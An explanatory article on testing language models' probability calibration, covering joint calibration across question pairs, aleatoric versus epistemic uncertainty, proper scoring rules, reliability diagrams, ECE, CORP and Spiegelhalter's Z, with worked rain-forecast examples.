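# Testing whether a language model's uncertainty is calibrated jointly across pairs of questions

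## Predicting one question and predicting two together

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text, including answers to questions. It can also give the probability that an answer is correct, such as 70% that it will rain tomorrow. These probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the answers turn out to be correct, so that about seven in ten answers given 70% are right in the long run. Most calibration tests take one question at a time. Joint calibration is stricter because it also requires correct probabilities for combinations of answers, such as the probability that two statements are both true or both false. A model can give the right probability for each of two questions and still be badly wrong about the pair, and testing the questions separately cannot reveal this error.

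### One question

An *outcome* is what turns out to be the case, here yes or no. A *probability forecast* gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers summing to 1, before the forecaster has seen which outcome occurred. As Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, the event can be in the past as long as the forecaster has no access to the answer, so a question about a medieval battle qualifies.

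A single event either happens or doesn't, so the difference between a forecast of 0.6 and a forecast of 0.9 is not obvious. Höltgen explains the difference in terms of many events. Roughly 60 of 100 events given 0.6 should occur, compared with roughly 90 of 100 given 0.9.

A forecaster's *single-question prediction* is the probability it gives each possible answer to one question. For a yes/no question, the probability of "yes" is enough, because the probability of "no" is one minus that.

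### Two questions

Question A asks whether it will rain tomorrow in a certain town, and question B asks the same about the next town along the coast. A *joint prediction* for the pair gives a probability to every combination of answers. With two yes/no questions there are four combinations, and a small table holds them all. Suppose that these are the true probabilities:

| | B: yes | B: no | Total for A |
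|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| A: no | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total for B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

The row and column totals are the single-question predictions, 0.7 for rain in each town. Statisticians call them *marginal* predictions because they appear in the margins of the table (Orloff and Bloom, 2014, *Joint Distributions, Independence*, MIT course notes).

Another forecaster might also give each town a 0.7 chance of rain but treat the two questions as *independent*, meaning that every cell equals its row total times its column total. This forecaster gives 0.49 to rain in both towns, 0.21 to rain in A only, 0.21 to rain in B only, and 0.09 to two dry towns. The forecast is exactly right for either town alone, but it gives two dry towns less than half their true probability.

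Many real systems are in this forecaster's position. For example, an ordinary neural network that sorts images into classes gives a separate prediction for each image. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) notes that multiplying these predictions gives a joint prediction, but one that treats every outcome as independent of the others.

*Conditional probability* is the probability of one answer once the other is known. It equals a cell divided by its row or column total. If it rains in A, the true probability of rain in B is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. If A stays dry, it is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. The independent forecaster gives 0.7 in both cases, because multiplying the two separate probabilities ignores the relationship between rain in A and rain in B.

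It often helps to summarize the relation between the two answers in one number, usually their *covariance*. Orloff and Bloom's *Covariance and Correlation* describes covariance as a measure of how much two variables vary together. For two yes/no questions, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, it is the probability of "both yes" minus the product of the two single probabilities of yes, which here is 0.60 − 0.49 = 0.11. *Correlation* puts covariance on a scale from −1 to 1 by dividing it by the product of the two answers' standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). Here that product is 0.21, so the correlation is about 0.52.

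### What the single predictions leave open

The two probabilities of 0.7 don't determine the correlation, which could be 0.52, 0 or some other value, but they limit the probability of rain in both towns. That probability is at most 0.7, because rain in both towns can't be more probable than rain in A. Each town is dry with probability 0.3, so the probability that at least one is dry is at most 0.6, and the probability of rain in both is at least 0.4. Any value from 0.4 to 0.7 is possible, and that value determines the other three cells.

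| Joint prediction | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible "both yes" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Independent | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |
| True probabilities | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Highest possible "both yes" | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |

All four rows give the same prediction for each town on its own. They differ only in *dependence*, the part of a joint prediction that the single-question predictions don't determine.

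If two yes/no questions have probabilities *a* and *b* of a yes, the probability that both answers are yes lies between *a* + *b* − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *b*. This range is widest when the forecaster is most unsure. Two probabilities of 0.5 allow anything from 0 to 0.5, while two probabilities of 0.95 allow only 0.90 to 0.95. Single-question predictions leave much more undetermined as the number of questions grows. A joint prediction for ten yes/no questions requires 1,023 independent numbers, and the ten single-question predictions supply only ten.

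### Two coins and two sorts of doubt

Two outcomes can be dependent even if neither causes the other, as with rain in neighbouring towns, when both depend on something the forecaster doesn't know. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a coin of unknown bias. One forecaster believes that the tosses are independent and that each lands heads with probability 2/3. The other believes that the coin always lands the same way, with probability 2/3 that it always lands heads and 1/3 that it always lands tails. Both give a probability of 1/3 that the next toss is tails. For two tails in a row, the first forecaster gives a probability of 1/9 and the second gives 1/3. For ten in a row, the first gives 1 in 59,049 and the second still gives 1/3.

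In both accounts, no toss influences another. For the second forecaster, the tosses are linked only because they depend on the same unknown coin, and seeing one toss would reveal which kind of coin it is. Wen and colleagues make the general point that outcomes that are independent once the facts are known become linked for anyone who does not know them.

The two forecasters are uncertain for different reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for a die) is due to chance, and more information would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty is due to a lack of knowledge, which more information would fix. The first forecaster's uncertainty about the next toss is all aleatoric and the second's is all epistemic, but both give the same probability of 1/3. Osband and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a drawing that a neural network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with probability 0.5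 each. People may be split over the drawing, or they may all use the same word and the network has had too little data to predict which. A joint prediction of two people's labels distinguishes these cases. When the first person says "rabbit", the probability that the second will too stays at 0.5 if people are split, but rises to 1 if they all agree.

The rain table mixes uncertainty shared by the two towns with uncertainty specific to each. Suppose a weather front arrives with probability 0.55 and brings rain to both towns for certain. Otherwise, scattered showers hit each town independently with probability 1/3. The probability of rain in both towns is then 0.55 + 0.45 × 1/9 = 0.6, and the probability that both stay dry is 0.45 × 4/9 = 0.2, so the table is the same as before. Anyone who knows whether the front is coming can treat the towns as independent. For one town, the variance of a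 yes/no answer with probability 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Not knowing about the front contributes 0.11, which equals the covariance between the towns, and the randomness of the showers contributes the remaining 0.10.

A model's calibrated 50% for heads may mean that it knows the coin is fair, or that it cannot tell apart coins with opposite biases. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) bases a method for distinguishing these cases on a proof about pairs of independent answers to the same question. If a model's predictions for such pairs are calibrated, the covariance it predicts within a pair equals the variance of the true probabilities among the cases it cannot tell apart. For two different questions, the covariance is less informative because it reflects only the uncertainty they share. A model may know almost nothing about either Peruvian football or Finnish tax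 law and still be right to predict no dependence between them.

The definition of epistemic uncertainty leaves open which information counts. A satellite picture would settle whether the front is coming, but a longer record of past rainfall would not. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a precise example. A hidden coin flip decides the outcomes in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where the outcomes are unrelated flips. No amount of that data reduces the uncertainty about the first region, while a single observation from the first region removes it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is removable depends on the data one is allowed to collect. Some researchers would drop the terms altogether. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way distinction has too many meanings and causes confusion.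 The distinction is still useful for interpreting a joint prediction, provided one specifies what the missing information would be.

### Events and correct answers

A language model can give a probability for an event whose outcome doesn't depend on what the model says, such as rain, or for whether its own answer is correct. For example, it might name a capital city and give a probability of 0.7 that the name is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses the term P(True) for the probability a model assigns to a specific answer being correct. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability, before the model has proposed any answer, that it will answer a given question correctly. They regard P(True) as a question about the world, since the world decides whether the answer is right, and P(IK)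 as a question about the model.

For yes/no questions, one can convert the probability of an event into the probability that the model's answer is correct, but for a pair of questions this can reverse the direction of the dependence. If a model answers yes to both rain questions, it is right twice when it rains in both towns. If it answers yes to A and no to B, it is right twice only when A is wet and B is dry, so the positive dependence between the events becomes a negative dependence between the correct answers. Models also may not treat the two kinds of probability alike. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models' confidence in the four options of a multiple-choice question, which should sum to 100%, averaged between 135% and 243% in total when a user had proposed the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the model had.

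A joint test applies to both. For correctness, the four cells are both answers right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong. Read this way, the rain table describes a model that gets 70% of each sort of question right but whose mistakes tend to come together, with both answers wrong 20% of the time, where independence would give 9%. These are *correlated errors*, which here means one model's errors across questions, though the phrase is also commonly used for several models' errors on the same question. In that second sense, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that different models' errors are correlated, and more strongly so for accurate models and for models from the same developer.

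We would expect such errors wherever two questions need the same missing fact. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for them by having small models answer whole sets of questions 30 to 100 times. In all twelve runs with independently drawn answers, the test detected no tendency for questions to be right or wrong together. It could easily have missed a small cluster of related questions, but a more basic reason for the result is that the model's knowledge does not change between passes, so each question keeps a fixed chance of a correct answer. Only the random draw of words varies, and Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, stress that this randomness is not the same as uncertainty about the world. Testing whether a shared gap in knowledge makes answers fail together therefore requires many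 pairs of questions rather than many repetitions of the same pair.

### Calibration for one question and for a pair

A forecaster has *single-question calibration* if 70% of the questions given probability 0.7 turn out yes, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. A forecaster has *joint calibration* if, among all the pairs given the same joint prediction, each of the four combinations of answers occurs as often as predicted. A jointly calibrated forecaster is also calibrated on the single questions in those pairs, because the probability of yes on one question is the sum of the probabilities of the two combinations in which its answer is yes. However, a forecaster can be calibrated on single questions without being jointly calibrated.

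Among 1,000 pairs of questions that behave like the two towns, an average of 600 come out yes twice, 200 come out no twice, and 200 are split evenly between the two mixed results. The independent forecaster predicted 490 double yeses, 90 double noes and 420 mixed results. Yet someone who counts the answers to each question separately finds about 700 yeses for question A and about 700 for question B, as this forecaster predicted.

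## How proper scoring rules grade a single prediction

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and the actual outcome into a number. It can grade a single forecast, whereas comparing forecasts with counts, as in the example of the 1,000 pairs, requires many questions with the same forecast. A forecaster's overall grade is the average score across questions. The rules below are losses, so lower scores are better, although some authors reverse the sign and treat them as rewards.

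Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed one of the first such rules in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He complained that existing grading schemes tempted forecasters to work out which forecast would score well instead of what the weather would do. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to state anything other than what they really expected.

### Proper and improper rules

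Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of yes is *q* and states the probability *f*. The forecaster's expected loss is *q* times the loss if the answer is yes, plus 1 − *q* times the loss if the answer is no. A scoring rule is *proper* if stating *f* = *q* always gives the lowest possible expected loss, and *strictly proper* if every other *f* gives a higher one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, technical report 2005, journal article 2007) gives these definitions.

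Some natural-looking rules are improper. Suppose the loss is 1 minus the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes rain has probability 0.7 and says so expects a loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Claiming to be certain of rain lowers the expected loss to 0.3, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Counting how often the answer rated more probable is right is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects the same result from stating 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99.

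In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved that a betting-style score seismologists had used to rank earthquake models is improper in general. They also found that the direction of its bias depends on which other forecasts are in the competition.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

For a yes/no question, the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Two lines show that it is strictly proper:

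Expected loss = *q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = *f*² − 2*qf* + *q*

= (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster has no influence over the second term, and the first is zero only when *f* = *q*.

Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubled every score and made the worst possible score 2 instead of 1. In the paper's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on the scale used here), while forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21 here).

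The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The loss is 0 for an outcome given probability 1, about 0.69 for one given 0.5, and infinite for one given 0. The expected loss is −*q* ln *f* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *f*). Its slope is zero only at *f* = *q*, where the loss is lowest, so this rule is strictly proper too.

Even a perfect forecaster has a positive expected loss on an uncertain question. The *excess score* removes this unavoidable part by subtracting the expected loss of the true probability. If *q* is now the true probability, the excess Brier score is (*f* − *q*)². The excess log score is

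*q* ln(*q*/*f*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*)),

which is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with logarithms to base 2.

In the town where rain has probability 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Saying 0.7 would give 0.21, so the excess is 0.04. The expected log score is 0.765, compared with 0.611 for saying 0.7, an excess of about 0.154 nats. The log score penalizes overconfidence more than an equal error in the other direction. A forecaster who says 0.5 also has an excess Brier score of 0.04, but an excess log score of only 0.082 nats.

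Computing an excess score requires the true probability, which nobody knows for most real questions. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this problem by asking language models about simulated worlds, including a city-building game. They typically ran each world forward 1,000 times from the same point and used the share of runs in which an event happened as its probability. The runs start from the complete state of the simulation, but the models read only a written report of it. Part of a model's excess score may therefore be due to information that no forecaster could have recovered from the report.

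### Rare events

The two rules can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders, most visibly when events are rare. Here are the excess scores for an event with a true probability of 0.01:

| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.001 | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.0004 | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |

If the true probability is 0.01, a forecast of 0.001 has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.03, because the Brier score depends on the difference between forecast and truth, and 0.001 is closer. It has a worse expected log score, which depends on ratios, because 0.001 is too low by a factor of ten while 0.03 is too high by a factor of three. Serafini and colleagues point out that whenever the true probability is below one half, a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than any forecast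 more than twice the truth.

*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) argues against using the score because it can favor a forecast that calls a possible event impossible. If an event happens one time in ten, a forecast of 0 gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1/4, even though any occurrence of the event proves the forecast of 0 wrong. This is compatible with strict propriety, which requires the true probability of 1/10 to get the best expected score but doesn't determine how the wrong forecasts rank. Serafini and colleagues instead recommend choosing the rule to suit the use. That seems more reasonable than a general ban, because wrongly calling an event impossible is disastrous in an earthquake alarm but may matter little elsewhere.

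Under the log score, a single outcome given probability 0 makes the whole average infinite. A common remedy is to cap the loss, but this can make the score improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, shows that this happens if one raises the probability of the actual outcome to at least 0.001 before taking the logarithm. Someone who believes that an event has probability 0.0005 then does better by stating 0, because the loss is the same if the event happens and smaller if it doesn't. Lee and colleagues instead move the forecast into the range from 0.001 to 0.999. All forecasts below 0.001 then get the same score, so a forecaster loses nothing by being honest.

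The log score was used for rare events because excess Brier scores barely separate forecasts of them. If the true probability and the forecast are both between 0 and 0.05, the excess can't exceed 0.0025. In the city simulation, all 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events. Their average forecasts ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, while the events' average probability was 0.015.

### Murphy's decomposition

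An average Brier score doesn't show what a forecaster is doing well or badly. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts, after grouping the questions by the probability the forecaster stated. *Reliability* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the share of yeses in each group, averaged over all questions. Despite its name, it measures error, so a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of 0. *Resolution* is the squared gap between each group's share of yeses and the overall share, also averaged over all questions. It is high if the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. *Uncertainty* is the overall share of yeses times the overall share of noes, and is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty.

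The weather front from the previous section gives an example. Of 1,000 days, 550 have a front and rain, and on the other 450 it rains 150 times, for 700 rainy days in all. Four forecasters predict rain in town A:

| Forecaster | Says on front days | Says on other days | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
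| Knows about the front | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Knows, but is too cautious | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.118 |
| Knows, but has it backwards | 1/3 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.544 |

The resolution of 0.11 equals the part of the variance that came from not knowing about the front. The last forecaster has the same resolution, because resolution does not depend on direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that, in the extreme case, a classifier that is always certain and always wrong has the highest possible resolution and a reliability error of 1.

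Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to get these numbers. The method replaces each stated probability with the share of yeses among the questions given that probability. For the cautious forecaster, 0.9 becomes 1 and 0.5 becomes 1/3, and the Brier score falls from 0.118 to 0.10. This improvement of 0.018 is the reliability. Resolution is the difference between the corrected score and 0.21, the score of someone who always states the overall share of yeses. The same subtractions work for the log score and any other proper score.

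When forecasts take many different values, analysts usually group similar ones together. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, points out that the decomposition is then exact only if each forecast equals its group's average. Very small groups cause a worse problem, because with one question per group, each group's share of yeses is 0 or 1 and resolution reaches its maximum however poor the forecasts are.

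### Sharpness and calibration

The first two forecasters in the table are both perfectly calibrated, but the second is far more useful because its forecasts are *sharper*, which for yes/no questions means closer to 0 or 1. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so without the calibration condition, anyone could be sharp by always saying 0 or 1.

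"Probabilistic Forecasts, Calibration and Sharpness" illustrates the principle with a simulation of 10,000 numerical outcomes. Each outcome came from a bell curve with a fixed spread and a centre that changed every time. One forecaster knew the centre, while another always gave the same wide curve, which covered all the centres. Two more gave distorted versions of the right curve. All four passed a standard calibration check, which looks at how often outcomes fall in each part of the predicted range. The first two forecasters' 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes. But the informed forecaster's intervals averaged 3.29 units wide and its log score was 1.41, compared with 4.65 units and 1.75 for the other (a lower score is better).

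Proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness. A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score is the average of *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the forecast probability. This is lower, and therefore better, for sharper forecasts. But sharpness is a reliable way to compare forecasts only if the calibration requirement is strict enough. Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts that meet a weak calibration requirement but are sharper on average than the true distributions.

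Because one number combines these qualities, a good average score doesn't prove calibration. The too-cautious forecaster is miscalibrated but scores 0.118, much better than the 0.21 of the calibrated forecaster who knows only the average. Easy questions can also hide miscalibration. Someone who gives 0.05 to events that happen 1% of the time overstates the risk fivefold, yet has an expected Brier score of 0.0115, far better than 0.21. The common mistakes listed in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) include inferring good calibration from a low score and inferring that a model is better because it has a lower score on a different dataset.

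Scores are directly comparable only when they come from the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on prediction-market questions, therefore compares two models only on the markets both had answered and takes the difference between their scores on each one. Gneiting and Raftery warn that "skill scores", which divide by the score of a reference forecast to adjust for unequal difficulty, are generally improper.

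### Where single-question scoring stops

The forecaster who knows the true joint probabilities for the two towns and the one who treats the towns as independent both give 0.7 for each town, so they get identical single-question scores every day.

The expected score doesn't depend on how the outcomes are related either. With forecasts of 0.7, the average Brier score for the two towns is 0.09 if both are wet, 0.29 if only one is, and 0.49 if both are dry. Under the true joint probabilities, the expected value is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the towns were independent, it would be 0.49 × 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.29 + 0.09 × 0.49 = 0.21. These are equal because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the parts are dependent. But dependence changes how much the average varies from sample to sample, which matters for significance tests.

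An analyst could shuffle the days for town B, keeping each forecast with its own outcome. The shuffle would destroy the relationship between the towns, but the average score and all three of Murphy's terms would stay the same.

If a forecaster gives each of two towns a 0.7 chance of rain and it rains in both, the two log losses sum to −ln 0.7 − ln 0.7 = −ln 0.49. This equals the loss for giving "both wet" a probability of 0.49. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes this equality for independent events. When events are dependent, adding the losses still grades every forecaster as if it had multiplied its single-question predictions. A forecaster that gave "both wet" its true probability of 0.6 gets credit for it only if the rule scores the joint prediction itself.

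## How calibration tests check single predictions

A good average score doesn't prove that a forecaster is calibrated, so statisticians test calibration separately. Most tests use two numbers for each question, the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes (or a correct answer) and 0 for no. They measure how badly the probabilities match the outcomes, then calculate the *p-value*, which is how often a calibrated forecaster would do at least as badly by chance. By convention, statisticians reject calibration when the p-value is below 0.05.

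A calibration test can reject a model even when the fault is small. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a big enough sample will always lead to a rejection, because real data never match the ideal exactly. If a model is right on 89% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the gap over 200 answers is about half a *standard error*, the typical size of a chance deviation. Over 100,000 answers, it is more than ten standard errors.

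### Reliability diagrams

A *reliability diagram* has stated probabilities on the horizontal axis and the share of yeses on the vertical axis. If the forecaster uses only a few distinct probabilities, the analyst plots one point for each. Otherwise, the analyst groups similar forecasts into *bins*, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and plots one point for each bin at its average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. Points below it mean that events happened less often than stated, which is overconfidence if the forecasts are a model's confidence in its own answers.

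How close a point on the diagram should be to the stated confidence depends on the number of questions. With 20 answers given at 0.7 confidence, the share of correct ones has a standard error of about 0.10, so a point at 0.55 is weak evidence of miscalibration. With 500 answers, the standard error is 0.02, and the same point would be strong evidence. To serve as a test, the diagram must also show how far a calibrated forecaster's points would stray by chance.

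### Expected calibration error

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. In each bin, it takes the gap between the average forecast and the share of yeses, ignoring the sign. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of questions:

ECE = Σ (questions in bin / all questions) × |share of yeses in bin − average forecast in bin|

The too-cautious rain forecaster from the previous section said 0.9 on the 55% of days when rain was certain and 0.5 on the other days, when the probability of rain was 1/3. The forecaster's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.167 = 0.13.

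Binning can bias the ECE in either direction. Chance gaps between stated probability and accuracy push it up, because the ECE uses their absolute values and they can't cancel. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 1,000 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins will have an ECE of about 0.03 on average, and with 100 bins it will be about 0.1. Wide bins can push the ECE down by hiding real errors. If half the answers in a bin have a stated probability of 0.61 and are right 70% of the time, while the other half have 0.69 and are right 60% of the time, the bin's average stated probability and its accuracy are both 0.65. Its gap is zero, although every forecast in it is off by 0.09. An ECE therefore means little without the number of questions and bins, and two models' values are comparable only if both numbers are the same.

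An analyst can turn the ECE into a test by keeping the stated probabilities and simulating outcomes many times as if those probabilities were correct. The simulations show which ECE values a calibrated forecaster would get, and the p-value is the share of simulated values at least as high as the observed ECE. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) notes that this resampling works with any measure of miscalibration. A rejection means the gaps are too large to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show where they are or whether the stated probabilities are too high or too low.

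### The CORP diagram

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, show that a reliability diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. They plotted daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, and the same forecasts gave drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

Their alternative, CORP, determines the bins from the data. It assumes that the true frequency of yeses never falls as the forecast rises. The method sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest, pools neighbours wherever the outcomes break this rule, and replaces each pooled forecast with the pool's share of yeses. Suppose forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are followed by no, yes, no, yes and yes. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so CORP pools them, and the recalibrated probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1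 and 1. The diagram plots these against the original forecasts, and each flat stretch is a bin. When CORP was applied to a leading European weather model's rain forecasts for Niamey, those between about 17% and 38% all became 12.5%, and those between about 40% and 81% became 48%, so the model had generally overestimated the chance of rain.

The improvement in the average score after recalibration measures miscalibration, as in Siegert's version of the Brier decomposition. In the five-forecast example, the Brier score falls from 0.15 to 0.10. The measure can't be negative, because the recalibrated forecasts always fit the data used for recalibration at least as well as the original forecasts do. Even a calibrated forecaster will therefore usually get a value above zero.

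To test calibration, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a *consistency band* around the diagonal. The band shows where the curve should lie if the forecasts are calibrated, so a curve outside it is evidence against calibration. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), which extends the method to other kinds of forecast, describes the band as pointwise, meaning it gives the expected range separately at each forecast value. A calibrated forecaster's curve can therefore leave a 90% band somewhere more than 10% of the time, so a short stretch outside the band is weak evidence against calibration.

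Assuming that frequencies rise with forecasts stabilizes the curve but limits what it can show. The rain forecaster who had the front backwards said 1/3 when rain was certain and 1 when its probability was 1/3. CORP pools these days into a flat line at 0.7. The line correctly marks the forecasts as miscalibrated but makes them look uninformative, even though swapping the two values would give excellent forecasts.

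### Forecasts of a number

Some questions have numerical answers, such as tomorrow's temperature, and the forecaster gives a probability distribution over the possible values. The *probability integral transform* (PIT) converts each outcome into the probability the forecaster gave to that value or anything lower. If the forecast is a bell curve centred on 20°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the temperature is 23°C, the PIT value is 0.93. A calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, because one outcome in ten should fall in the lowest tenth of its forecast distribution, one in ten in the next tenth, and so on.

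The usual display is a histogram of PIT values, which should be roughly flat. A U shape means too many outcomes landed in the tails, so the forecasts were too narrow. If the true standard deviation in the temperature example were 3°C, for instance, 27% of outcomes would fall outside the forecaster's 90% interval. A hump means the forecasts were too wide, and a slope means they were consistently too high or too low. A standard test of uniformity, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, gives a p-value. Rejection means the outcomes did not behave like draws from the stated distributions. Passing is less informative, because all four forecasters in the simulation by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery passed this check, including two with distorted forecasts.

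Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery also use the term *marginal calibration*, which is easy to confuse with the calibration of marginal (single-question) predictions. In forecast verification, it means more narrowly that the average of all the forecast distributions matches the overall distribution of outcomes. For yes/no questions, this requires only that the average stated probability equal the overall share of yeses. A forecaster could say 0.9 for half the questions and 0.5 for the rest, when the true frequencies are 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, and still pass, because both averages are 0.7. *On Individual Risk* (2014) calls the yes/no version "overall calibration" and treats it as a minimal sanity check. Forecasters who fail it do so even though their own probabilities implied that they were practically certain to pass.

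### Spiegelhalter's Z

The statistician David Spiegelhalter introduced a test in 1986 that needs no bins. According to *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026), it is one of the most widely used formal calibration tests in machine learning and clinical prediction. It compares the forecaster's Brier score with the score that the forecasts themselves imply. If a forecast *f* is right, its expected Brier score is *f*(1 − *f*). For an outcome *y* of 0 or 1, the difference between the actual and expected scores simplifies to

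(*y* − *f*)² − *f*(1 − *f*) = (*y* − *f*)(1 − 2*f*).

The test adds up these differences and divides by the standard deviation that the sum would have if every forecast were right and the outcomes were independent:

Z = Σ(*y* − *f*)(1 − 2*f*) / √[Σ(1 − 2*f*)² *f*(1 − *f*)]

If a forecaster is calibrated and answers enough questions, Z approximately follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a value beyond ±1.96 has a p-value below 0.05. In a simulation from the calzone software's documentation page, *Spiegelhalter's Z-test*, the test wrongly rejected calibrated forecasts 4.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

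Suppose a language model gives 200 answers a probability of 0.9 each, and 164 are right instead of the expected 180. The numerator is (164 − 180) × (1 − 1.8) = 12.8. The denominator is √(200 × 0.64 × 0.09) ≈ 3.39, so Z is about 3.8 and the p-value is about 0.0002. A positive Z means the Brier score is worse than the forecasts imply, here because the model is overconfident.

Z can also miss large errors because it combines them into a single number. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 100 answers and gets 82 right, and assigns 0.7 to another 100 and gets 86 right, the two errors cancel exactly and Z is 0. A reliability diagram would show both errors. Forecasts of 0.5 do not affect Z because their weight, 1 − 2*f*, is zero.

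### When the outcomes are related

The calculation for the 200 answers assumed that whether one answer is right has no bearing on the others. Suppose instead that each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because all the questions come from one subject that the model may have learned well or badly. The expected number of right answers is still 180 if the model is calibrated, but the number varies more from one batch of questions to another. Its variance grows by a factor of

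1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05 = 10.95,

so the standard error grows by a factor of about 3.3. Z falls from 3.8 to about 1.1, which a calibrated model would exceed in one direction or the other about a quarter of the time. The 200 answers carry as much evidence as 18 independent ones.

More answers from the same subject would barely help, because however many there are, the standard error of the share of right answers can't fall below √(0.09 × 0.05) ≈ 0.067, which is close to the observed gap of 0.08. Spreading the questions across subjects would help much more. With ten questions from each of 20 unrelated subjects, and the same correlation only within a subject, Z would still be about 3.1.

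The single batch also can't be used to estimate how large this shared correlation is. A calibrated model that had bad luck with its one subject produces the same pattern of right and wrong answers as an overconfident model with independent errors. Telling them apart requires several batches or an assumption, so even a test of single predictions depends on a view about how outcomes are correlated. The same is true of simulated p-values for the ECE and of CORP's bands. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their bands require the cases to be independent, or at least exchangeable (their order carries no information), but the usual simulation also draws each outcome separately, so it leaves out any shared luck.

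Bank supervisors have long faced this problem because a recession makes many borrowers default together. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a staff paper from the European Banking Authority, adjusts the standard test of default forecasts to account for correlation between borrowers and between years.

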